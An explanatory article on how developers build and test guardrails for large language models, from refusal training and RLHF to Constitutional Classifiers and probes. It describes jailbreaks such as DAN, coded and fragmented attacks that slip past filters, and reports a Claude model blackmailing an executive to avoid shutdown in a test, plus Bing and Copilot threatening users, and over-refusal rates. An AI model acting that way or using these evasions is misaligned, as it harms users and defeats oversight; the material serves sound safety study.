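# Guardrails around large language models: how developers limit harmful output, and why models trained on human writing can be persuaded past the limits

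## What are guardrails, and what are they meant to stop?

Guardrails, or safeguards, are the measures that developers of large language models take to prevent or limit harmful output. A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are built on these models. Developers build some guardrails into the model itself by training it to decline certain requests. Other guardrails are outside the model, including filters on what goes in and what comes out, staff who review suspicious conversations, and rules that let a company close a user's account.

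### From text predictor to assistant

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a large body of text, most of it written by people and much of it from the internet. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the actual next token gets a slightly higher probability. *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*, a Science News explainer from early 2024, reported that the largest models have 100 billion parameters or more and are trained on several terabytes of text, equivalent to millions of novels. To write, the finished model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

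To predict the next word well, a model has to pick up on things like plot and style. *The many masks LLMs wear*, an essay on chatbot personalities in the newsletter Understanding AI, gives the example of a mystery novel that breaks off just before the detective names the murderer. A model can only predict the name reliably if it has followed the plot. In the essay's example of style, the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was given 143 words of an article newer than the model itself, and it correctly named the journalist who wrote it. Pretraining thus produces a model that is good at imitating whoever might have written the text so far. Developers expect some of this to last into the finished product. In its constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic says it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given how much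 human text went into its training.

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text accurately, whether the text is a cake recipe, a threat, a racist tirade or a set of bomb-making instructions. A model that becomes good at predicting all four can also produce them. A base model, which has had only pretraining, will explain how to make an illegal drug if the preceding text leads that way. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Science News that anyone who used a model at this stage would get plausible internet content, a lot of it inappropriate.

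Developers filter the worst of the harmful text out of the training data, though some slips through. A harder problem is that dangerous knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge. A model trained only on reputable textbooks might still learn enough chemistry to tell someone how to poison a person.

Base models are also awkward to use. Given a question about the capital of France, one may respond with more quiz questions about other capitals, since such lists are common online. Researchers found that they could get an answer by formatting the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant and having the model write the assistant's reply. The second stage, post-training, makes the model respond as the assistant by default. In an early 2022 paper on a model called InstructGPT, OpenAI described first training a base model on example chats written by people. It then hired 40 contractors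 to rank the model's replies against guidelines, and used the rankings to train the model to produce the kind of reply that ranked well.

Developers also use post-training to teach a model which requests to decline. Their methods have grown more elaborate over time. Anthropic, for instance, uses its constitution at several stages of training, and has Claude generate practice conversations and rank possible replies based on that document.

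There is some dispute about how deeply this second stage changes a model. Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told Science News that alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model behave acceptably, changes only how the model expresses things, and that information about bombs is still in there. This is one researcher's interpretation rather than a measurement, but it fits with the large developers' practice of putting further checks around models they have already trained to refuse.

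### A short history, 2021 to 2025

Early on, OpenAI tried to prevent harmful output partly by controlling who could build on its models. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that developers could not use its models for Tweet or Instagram generators. For a while, it reviewed applications before they went live. On November 9, 2022, it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would instead rely on automated and manual monitoring for violations.

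ChatGPT reached the public later that month, and users began testing its limits. By December they were circulating a prompt called DAN, short for "do anything now". It asked ChatGPT to play a chatbot with no rules, and in that role the model produced content it would otherwise have refused to provide. DAN is the classic example of a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Over the following year, users wrote a new version each time OpenAI blocked the last, for at least 13 rounds.

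Developers responded by collecting large sets of known jailbreaks and training their models against them. According to Understanding AI, these efforts now mostly stop casual users and simple role-play. Experts still get through regularly. Some do it as red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weak points.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in a December 2025 briefing, *Science & Tech Spotlight*, that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards in place. GAO explained that these systems cannot easily tell a harmless request from a malicious one.

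### Three different failures

People use the word "guardrails" for protection against several quite different things, and it helps to separate them.

Sometimes a user wants harmful help, such as malware or a way to hurt a person, and the model provides it when asked. Most jailbreaks are of this kind.

Models sometimes produce disturbing content that nobody asked for. In early 2023 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose spent two hours talking to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The chatbot told him that it wanted to hack other computers, and it encouraged him to leave his wife. GAO also counts it as harmful when a system fails to discourage a user's interest in self-harm.

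Sometimes a model with access to tools or accounts does something it has no authority to do. Anthropic gave a Claude model free access to a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. In some runs, the model tried to blackmail him. The setting was artificial (the whole email system held 11 messages), so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

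Guardrails on output are mainly meant to stop harmful help and disturbing replies. Unauthorised action raises further questions about what a system may access and who supervises it. It is relevant here only where the same safeguards, such as monitoring, also apply to output.

The first two failures can be hard to tell apart. In February 2024 a Reddit user found that Microsoft's Copilot would threaten people with torture and death when asked a question that presumed it had taken a grandiose new name and demanded worship. The user had invited this character, but presumably not to obtain anything dangerous. Microsoft called the prompt an exploit and patched it within days.

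### What the rules forbid

Each large developer publishes a usage policy, a set of rules about what people may do with its products. Separate documents, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, describe how the model should behave. The usage policy is still the plainest public list of what a company wants its guardrails to stop.

Three such policies overlap heavily: OpenAI's (version effective November 20, 2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (effective November 12, 2026, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas), and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). The table groups their main prohibitions.

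| Category | What the policies rule out |
|---|---|
| Weapons | Help with developing or obtaining weapons, above all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones |
| Violence and hate | Threats, harassment, incitement, terrorism and violent extremism |
| Self-harm | Promoting or facilitating suicide or self-harm |
| Children | Sexual abuse material, grooming and other exploitation of minors |
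| Sexual content | Intimate images of people without their consent; in some policies, explicit material in general |
| Cyber misuse | Malware, phishing and attacks on other people's systems |
| Crime and fraud | Illegal goods and substances, scams and deceptive impersonation |
| Privacy | Tracking people, or exploiting their personal data, without consent |
| Elections | Interference with voting, or misleading claims about democratic processes |
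| Circumvention | Getting round the safeguards themselves |

The three policies differ in some details. Anthropic bans sexually explicit content outright, and Google also bans it, giving pornography as its example. OpenAI bans sexual violence, non-consensual material and anything that sexualises children, but has no general ban on explicit writing about adults. Google's policy, the oldest of the three, has no separate entry for weapons, which would have to come under its bans on terrorism and illegal activity.

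Developers treat fiction unevenly, which matters because a user can have a good reason to ask for a dark story or can use a story to disguise a dangerous request. Google says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work. Anthropic exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction from its rule against impersonation, but its ban on sexualising minors explicitly covers fictional settings and role-play.

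A side effect of the rules in the last row of the table is that outsiders who red-team these products without permission risk losing their accounts. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without its authorisation, and OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing".

A refusal is when a model applies rules like these and declines a request. For example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's email, and the chatbot replies that it can't help with that. Over-refusal is when the system declines or blocks something harmless. A user might ask how to kill a frozen program on a laptop and be refused because the chatbot reacts to the word "kill". The opposite mistake is letting something harmful through, and both mistakes come from the difficulty that GAO described. A developer who makes a system stricter to stop more harmful content will usually get more over-refusals, unless the system also becomes better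 at telling harmful cases from harmless ones.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a commercial chatbot how a character in a thriller might build a weapon. Products differ in which checks they apply and in what order, but one with a full set of safeguards would handle the request roughly as follows.

1. **The setting.** The user has already accepted the usage policy. The company that runs the chatbot has written a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A bank might use one to keep its assistant on the subject of bank accounts. System prompts can also do damage. When the Grok bot on the social network X began posting antisemitic messages in July 2025, its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised update that had added instructions to the bot's context, among them not to worry about offending the "politically correct".

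2. **The input check.** A classifier may examine the message before the model replies. A classifier is a separate and usually smaller model that sorts material into allowed and not allowed, much as an email service sorts out spam. If it flags the request, the system can stop there.

3. **The model's own response.** If the message gets through, the model's training comes into play. It may refuse. It may also give a safe completion, which helps as far as the safety rules allow: here, a tense workshop scene with no usable instructions in it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this approach to questions about violence. The company aims to allow factual, historical and educational discussion while leaving out the operational detail.

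4. **The output check.** Another classifier may examine the reply, and can block it before the user sees all of it. Anthropic tells users that running into a block does not by itself mean they have broken the rules. It also runs programmes through which people in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards.

5. **Monitoring.** The conversation can still attract attention after the reply has gone out. OpenAI looks for signs of misuse with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. It points out that a message may look harmless alone and worrying as part of a pattern, within one long conversation or across several. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes a similar mix of automated scanning and manual checks for developers who use Gemini.

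6. **Human review and action.** At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged conversations in context. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer investigation or ban the user, who can appeal. Where the company sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, it notifies the police.

A novelist with an innocent question would normally get a useful answer at the third step and never notice the others. The later steps are mostly meant to catch errors in the earlier ones.

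Using several safeguards in a row, so that one can catch what another misses, is called defence in depth. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers adopting this approach to limit the damage when a single safeguard fails. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an article on the report's findings, reproduces the report's picture of the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, in which a hole in one slice is usually covered by another.

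If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one harmful request in a thousand would get past all three. But the mistakes may well be related, because the layers often consist of similar models trained on similar text. A thriller plot that misleads the main model might also mislead the classifier. In the worst case, every layer would miss the same requests, and three layers would let through one in ten, as many as a single layer would.

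## How is a model trained to decline harmful requests?

A developer must first decide which requests a model should decline. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude, and each company trains its models to follow its own document. The training methods have changed several times since 2022, usually to fix a weakness in the previous method.

### The rules at OpenAI

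OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, it released the current version on October 29, 2026, reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company also dropped most of its detailed style advice and added explicit guidance on supporting human oversight, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

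The rules on harm seem to have changed less. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the new text with the old and found the ranking of instructions much the same. The "red line" principles, which rule out any use of the models for purposes such as terrorism, child abuse or weapons of mass destruction, were unchanged. The details below come from the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), so some of the wording may have changed since.

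OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Root rules are at the top, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them are system rules, which OpenAI can vary by product or by the user's age, then instructions from developers who build on the model, then instructions from users. Guidelines, at the bottom, are defaults that context can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing. Web pages, attached files and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it.

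OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) illustrates the ranking with two requests. The model should generally agree to roast a user who asks for it, because the rule against abuse is only a default. If a user asks for help making a bomb, a hard rule forbids the model from helping.

OpenAI instructs the model not to let a lower-level message change how it interprets a higher-level rule, whether the message is a command to ignore earlier instructions or a moral appeal. Under this policy, no argument from a user should persuade the model to set aside a root rule.

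The October 2025 text sorts most forbidden content into three classes:

| Class | Examples | When the model may produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Never, whether fictional or real |
| Restricted | Detailed instructions for weapons or illegal drugs; private personal data | Only when reworking text that the user supplied, for instance by translating it |
| Sensitive | Erotica, extreme gore | Where the context suits it, such as art, science, history or news |

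For creative work, the class of content matters more than the quality of the story. A horror writer can ask for gore, since an artistic context can make it acceptable, but can't get a working drug recipe for a character to read aloud, because context makes no difference to restricted content. The model may describe a drug in general terms, but it should leave out exact quantities, temperatures and durations. OpenAI is stricter with teenagers. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it added principles in December 2025 under which the model should refuse violent or sexualised immersive role-play with them.

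A user's stated intent also affects whether the model should refuse. In one pair of examples in the Model Spec, a user wants the volume of a spherical bomb. The model should calculate it without first asking what he intends, but should refuse if he says he is buying explosives for the bomb.

OpenAI acknowledges that a user can reframe a request to get information that the model would otherwise withhold. The model should decline to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but it should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for. A thief could therefore get this information by posing as a shopkeeper. OpenAI considers such deception misuse by the user and leaves it to the usage policies. It argues that withholding everything with a possible bad use would be impractical.

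### The rules at Anthropic

Anthropic relies more on judgement than OpenAI does. thezvi writes that OpenAI sets rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue. In an article featured by the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, Yuval Shany observes that many parts of the constitution are broad principles rather than clear-cut rules. But he also finds concrete tools in it, including ranked priorities and hard constraints, which are limits Claude should never cross.

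The constitution also ranks instructions. It distinguishes three "principals" whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Shany notes that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over the others'. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* adds that the company may give Claude further guidelines on specific matters, such as cybersecurity requests or jailbreaking strategies. Claude should put these guidelines ahead of general helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution as a whole.

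In *Claude's constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic tells Claude to handle harmful requests that fall short of a hard constraint by considering everyone who might send the same message and choosing the reply that would work out best across all of them. A question about which household chemicals are dangerous together comes mostly from curious or careful people, so a helpful answer does more good than harm. Claude should refuse to help with a mass-casualty weapon even if only one sender in a million is malicious. When a writer wants a realistic crime in a story, Claude should weigh the value of the creative work against the chance that someone could use the information to cause harm.

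### Learning from human rankings

A written rule has no effect until training changes the model's parameters. OpenAI's work on InstructGPT set the pattern for training models with people's judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Example chats give a model good replies to imitate, but no information about which of its own replies are bad. RLHF adds that information in three steps.

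1. **Collect comparisons.** The model writes several replies to the same prompt, between four and nine in the case of InstructGPT. A contractor ranks them from best to worst.

2. **Fit a reward model.** Developers train a second model to give a score, r(x, y), to a reply y to a prompt x. For each pair in which the contractor preferred reply A to reply B, the training makes this quantity smaller:

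   −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which serves as the predicted probability that a person would prefer A. The prediction is 50% if the two scores are equal and about 88% if A scores two points higher.

3. **Optimise against it.** The chat model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

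In the third step, developers look for the model that maximises the average value of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives reply y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is that probability before this step began. The average is over the training prompts and the model's replies to them. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and β sets its size. If training has made a reply ten times as likely, the penalty is β times 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. OpenAI also tried adding a term that kept the model good at predicting ordinary text.

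A model learns to refuse harmful requests even though these formulas have no term for refusal. The contractors' guidelines favour declining such requests, the reward model learns that preference, and the chat model then receives a higher reward for declining.

InstructGPT did well on helpfulness. People preferred the replies of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but it produced more when the prompt asked for toxic text. A model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following harmful ones, unless raters specifically reward it for declining.

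RLHF has other drawbacks. People have to read a lot of disturbing material to rank it. They reward what they like, which can include flattery. The rules exist only implicitly, in many thousands of rankings, so a developer who changes a rule may have to collect new rankings.

### Replacing human labels with written principles

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in December 2022 to reduce the need for human judgements about harm. It also wanted a model that would explain its objections to harmful requests. Its contractors had often rewarded evasive replies to such requests, and the resulting models tended to say only that they couldn't answer.

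The method starts with a model that Anthropic has trained only to be helpful, so it complies with most requests. In the first phase, this model answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful. It then receives a written principle, picked at random from a short list, and an instruction to criticise its answer using that principle. After the critique, it rewrites the answer to remove the problem. The cycle can repeat with other principles. Anthropic then trains the model on the revised answers so that it gives similar ones at the first attempt.

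The second phase resembles RLHF, except that an AI model replaces people in judging harmlessness. The model being trained writes two replies to a harmful prompt, and the AI model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train the reward model. People still rank replies for helpfulness.

Anthropic used 16 principles and about 183,000 harmful prompts, most of them written by a model. Crowdworkers then talked to the competing models and chose between their replies. The crowdworkers judged the second-phase models less harmful than models trained on human rankings of harm, and the second-phase models were rarely evasive. Anthropic also found that too much of this training made replies preachy, with stock reassurances that had little to do with the question.

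Those 16 principles were single sentences, very different from the present constitution. But Anthropic's current training still uses the basic idea of having a model judge replies by a written standard.

### Having the model reason about the rules

Both methods train the model on the results of applying the rules, so it may never learn the rules themselves. It has to infer from examples which requests to decline, and it can get this wrong when a request looks unlike anything in training, such as a harmful question in code or inside a long story.

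OpenAI addressed this in December 2024 with deliberative alignment, a training method for its reasoning models. Before they reply, these models write out their working in a chain of thought, which users normally don't see in full.

1. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy. It works through how the policy applies, then answers.
2. A judge model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
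3. OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers. The model now has to reproduce the relevant rules from memory.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, with the judge scoring the model's replies against the policy. At this stage, the judge does not see the chain of thought. OpenAI was concerned that scoring it might teach the model to disguise its reasoning.

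Suppose a user asks for something illegal in an encoded message. A model trained this way can decode the message, recall the policy's rule that disguised requests be treated like plain ones, and refuse. OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted more jailbreaks than the earlier GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, since o1 was also more capable and spent longer on each answer.

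OpenAI's account of the Model Spec says that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI says deliberative alignment helps with this but is not a complete solution.

### Scoring the reply instead of the request

Refusal training teaches a model to decide whether a request is acceptable, and then to comply fully or decline. This choice can be awkward even for a model that reasons well about policy. Many requests are dual-use, meaning that the same information can serve a good purpose or a bad one, and the user's words often don't show whether such a request is acceptable.

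With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI introduced training for safe completions. The reward depends on what the model writes rather than on a verdict about the person asking. One score, s, measures whether the reply stays within the safety policy. Another, h, measures how helpful it is, and a useful alternative or a clear explanation of a refusal can earn some credit. OpenAI multiplies them:

reward = s × h

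With both scores between 0 and 1, a detailed but dangerous reply might get s = 0 and h = 1, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might get s = 1 and h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A careful partial answer with s = 1 and h = 0.7 would earn 0.7, so training would favour it. (These scores are invented for illustration.)

A user might ask which cleaning products he should never store together and what happens if they mix. He may have small children and a crowded cupboard, or he may want to make a toxic gas.

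A refusal-trained model can either decline the question or answer it in full. A worried parent learns nothing when the model treats the question as a request for a weapon and declines. If the model instead treats the question as harmless and answers, the user might then ask, in the same worried tone, what amounts would be dangerous in a small room. The model may give figures because it has already accepted the innocent reading.

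A safe-completion model can answer the first question the same way whether he is a parent or a poisoner. It can list the kinds of product to keep apart, warn that some combinations give off dangerous fumes, and advise him to get into fresh air and call for help if he notices any. When he asks about amounts, it can leave out figures, warn that no mixture is safe, and repeat the advice about fresh air. These answers are almost as useful to a parent as full ones would be, and they give a poisoner little information that isn't on the label.

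OpenAI compared the two approaches in controlled experiments and in its production models. It reported that safe-completion training made models more helpful and improved safety, particularly on dual-use requests, and that the remaining failures were less severe. That makes sense, since a refusal-trained model that misjudges a harmful request can comply fully. In September 2025 OpenAI changed the Model Spec's guidance on refusals to match the new approach.

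The method still depends on correctly identifying which details are dangerous. A patient user could also collect several partial answers, each acceptable alone, and combine them. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, a flat refusal is still appropriate for plainly malicious requests.

### How developers measure the result

OpenAI now tests its models largely by their safe completion rate. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the company's flagship model that September, defines this as the share of test conversations in which neither the model's reply nor its actions break OpenAI's safety policies. A model that refused everything would score perfectly, so OpenAI separately measures how often its models refuse legitimate requests.

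The main test set consists of conversations representative of difficult cases from real use. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, because recent models had scored close to the maximum on an older set. The failure rates are therefore a poor guide to ordinary conversations. OpenAI also runs these tests without the filters and other safeguards that surround the model in its products, to measure the trained behaviour by itself.

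Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across these safety evaluations. OpenAI describes the change as a Pareto improvement, meaning the model got better at handling harmful requests safely without becoming less helpful on legitimate ones. It also reported significant gains in tests of conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk.

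These are the company's own tests, graded against its own policies. The company warns that both the policies and the graders change, so scores from older system cards are generally not comparable. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a separate OpenAI test suite meant to measure how well models follow the full range of the company's published rules, the Model Spec. OpenAI reports broad improvement on this suite over time and attributes a small part of it to judging older models by newer rules.

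Anthropic reports a similar pair of numbers, an over-refusal rate and a harmless response rate, which is the share of policy-breaking requests that the model answers acceptably. The first figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*. The figures for Opus 4.5 and the over-refusal rate for Opus 4.1 come from a commentary, *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. The last two rows come from *Section 8*, part of a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card.

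| Claude model | Harmless response rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 97.27% | not given |
| Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 0.13% |
| Opus 4.5 | 99.78% | 0.23% |
| Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |

Anthropic has changed its tests between models, so only neighbouring figures from the same source can be compared fairly. Opus 4.1 had a failure rate of 1.24%, less than half the 2.73% rate of Opus 4. Mythos Preview refused far fewer harmless requests than Opus 4.6, but it also complied with more harmful ones. Its overall score on harmful requests was nearly 98%, yet it failed more than a quarter of the time in one category, illegal and controlled substances, where Opus 4.6 failed less than 5% of the time. That category accounted for almost all of the difference between the two models on harmful requests.

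In more recent models, reducing one kind of error doesn't always increase the other. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had high harmless response rates and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. It also found that safety instructions in its chat product's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than with no system prompt. Sonnet 5, released a month earlier, did show the trade-off. In tests of cyber-related coding requests, Anthropic found that it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

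## What checks surround a model in use, and what do they cost?

Developers put further checks around a model because users keep finding ways past its trained refusals. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that current training methods are not robust enough to make a model reject harmful requests reliably. Some checks act before the reply, some while the model is writing it, and some days or weeks later. Every check has a drawback, which may be extra computing, a delay, or a harmless request blocked by mistake.

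### Checks before and during the reply

The first check is the system prompt, which an operator can use to ask for extra care with a topic such as self-harm. It costs very little, and the operator can rewrite it in minutes. It also seems to help, since Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with safety instructions in its system prompt, as noted above. But a system prompt can't block anything by itself. It only gives the model more text to follow, so a jailbreak that gets the model to disregard its training may get it to disregard the system prompt too.

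An input classifier is a separate model, so it can block a request even if the main model would have answered it. However, it checks only the request, and some requests look harmless until the answer makes their purpose clear.

An activation classifier, or probe, works on the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Developers train the probe to recognise patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany harmful content.

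An output classifier checks what the model has written. It would be most accurate if it checked the complete reply, but chatbot users expect to see the words as the model produces them, so the classifier has to check unfinished text continuously.

Across their versions, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers use all three kinds of classifier, and the company has published detailed tests of them. They are designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, rather than everything the usage policy forbids.

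### From written rules to a trained filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version. Its "constitution" is a list, in ordinary English, of the kinds of content the filter should block and the kinds it should allow, and is separate from the document that governs Claude's general behaviour. In the constitution for chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and the forbidden list includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The team considered the allowed list essential for limiting over-refusals.

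To train a classifier on these rules, Anthropic needs a great many examples of both kinds. It has models write most of them.

1. **Questions.** A model that Anthropic has trained only to be helpful writes questions covering all the categories, allowed and forbidden.
2. **Answers.** The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
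3. **Variations.** Anthropic translates and paraphrases the examples and combines them with known jailbreak techniques, while keeping their meaning.
4. **New attacks.** A model receives descriptions of known techniques and writes further attacks, including some that unfold over several messages.
5. **Ordinary text.** Anthropic adds harmless material from contractors, so that the classifiers also learn what normal use looks like.

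If a new danger emerges, the company can change the rules and generate a new set of examples.

Anthropic used this material to train two classifiers. The input classifier screens the user's prompt. It is also trained to block attempts to set up a code with the model, since a coded reply might get past the output classifier.

The output classifier estimates, after each token t, the probability pₜ that the complete reply will turn out to be harmful. Its training minimises

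λ · L(text) + Σₜ L(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. L(y, pₜ) is a penalty that grows as the estimate pₜ moves away from y, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the reply. L(text) is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. It limits how much the new task can distort the underlying language model, and λ sets its weight.

If the estimate pₜ exceeds a threshold at any point, the system cuts off the reply there, so the user may see only a harmless opening. Because a single high estimate ends the reply, Anthropic gradually changed the training to use the highest estimate so far instead of the current one.

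### What the 2025 version blocked, and at what price

Sharma and colleagues tested two rather different systems. The first was a prototype built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a report. About 183 took an active part, looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer ten questions about these weapons. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and the best estimate is 4,720. None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

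The prototype achieved this partly by being so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a commercial product.

For the second system, Anthropic used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanded the list of allowed content and covered only chemical weapons. The system blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts unlike those in its training data, compared with 14% for Claude without the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing cost of running the model by 23.7%.

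The human red-teamers never attacked this second system, so Anthropic's 0.38-point figure comes from a different filter than the one that faced 3,000 hours of attack. The breadth of the rules also affects the false-positive rate. With the prototype's wider rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method had a rate of about 1.74%.

The team also compared the layers on a sample of the red-teamers' prompts. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model trained only to be helpful, and about 14% against one that had also been trained to decline harmful requests. Adding the prototype's input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding its output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. Refusal training had a small effect partly because many red-teamers had reworded their questions to sound innocent, which would make a trained model less likely to refuse.

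### Judging the question and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that the first version handled badly in further tests. In one, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, where an input classifier may miss them, and the main model puts them together. In the other, the model answers in disguised language, such as innocent code words. An output classifier that examines only the reply may miss this, because the answer makes sense only to someone who has read the request.

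These disguises also made the model less capable. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% with one disguise and 32% with another. An attacker might therefore get past the filter but receive a poor answer. However, the gap between the two disguises suggests that someone could find one that weakens the model less.

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then checks the reply together with the prompt, in batches of tokens, as the model writes. An odd remark about food flavourings is easier to recognise as coded language when the classifier also has the message that set up the code.

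This classifier was more robust, but it cost 50% more to run than the old pair. Anthropic then reduced the cost by having a smaller classifier screen every exchange and pass about 10% of them to a larger one. It's acceptable for the smaller classifier to flag too many exchanges, because it sends them for a second check instead of refusing them.

### Classifiers on internal activity

In the final 2026 system, a probe replaced the smaller classifier. At each token, a simple probe computes

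p = σ( w · a + b )

Here a is the list of activations at that point, w is a list of learned weights, one per activation, and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds the products and b. σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, as in the reward model described earlier.

The probe uses activations that the main model already computes to write a reply, so it adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

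Anthropic improved the probe considerably with two changes to its training. It averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word would not set off an alarm. It also gave more weight to the tokens where the score most strongly indicated harm.

The second change is needed because each exchange in the training data has a single label covering all of it. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same polite question, and ordinary training would push the probe towards rating that harmless question 50% likely to be harmful. Under Anthropic's weighting, a token with a score of 3 counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −2. The probe can therefore give the opening a low score and still give a high one when the harmful part arrives.

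The company tried the complete system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe ran on every exchange and passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combined the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 would combine to −0.25, so a strong "harmless" score from the larger classifier can outweigh a moderate "harmful" score from the probe.

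The table shows the design at each of its four stages, using figures from Cunningham and colleagues. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got more than five of eight test questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
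| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two stages, smaller classifier first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Final system, probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the final system needs 3.5% of the computing the older filter did. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts this at roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

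The improvement in false refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic reports. That figure compares the 0.05% rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own tests, it refused 0.073% of traffic, so by that measure the drop is about a third.

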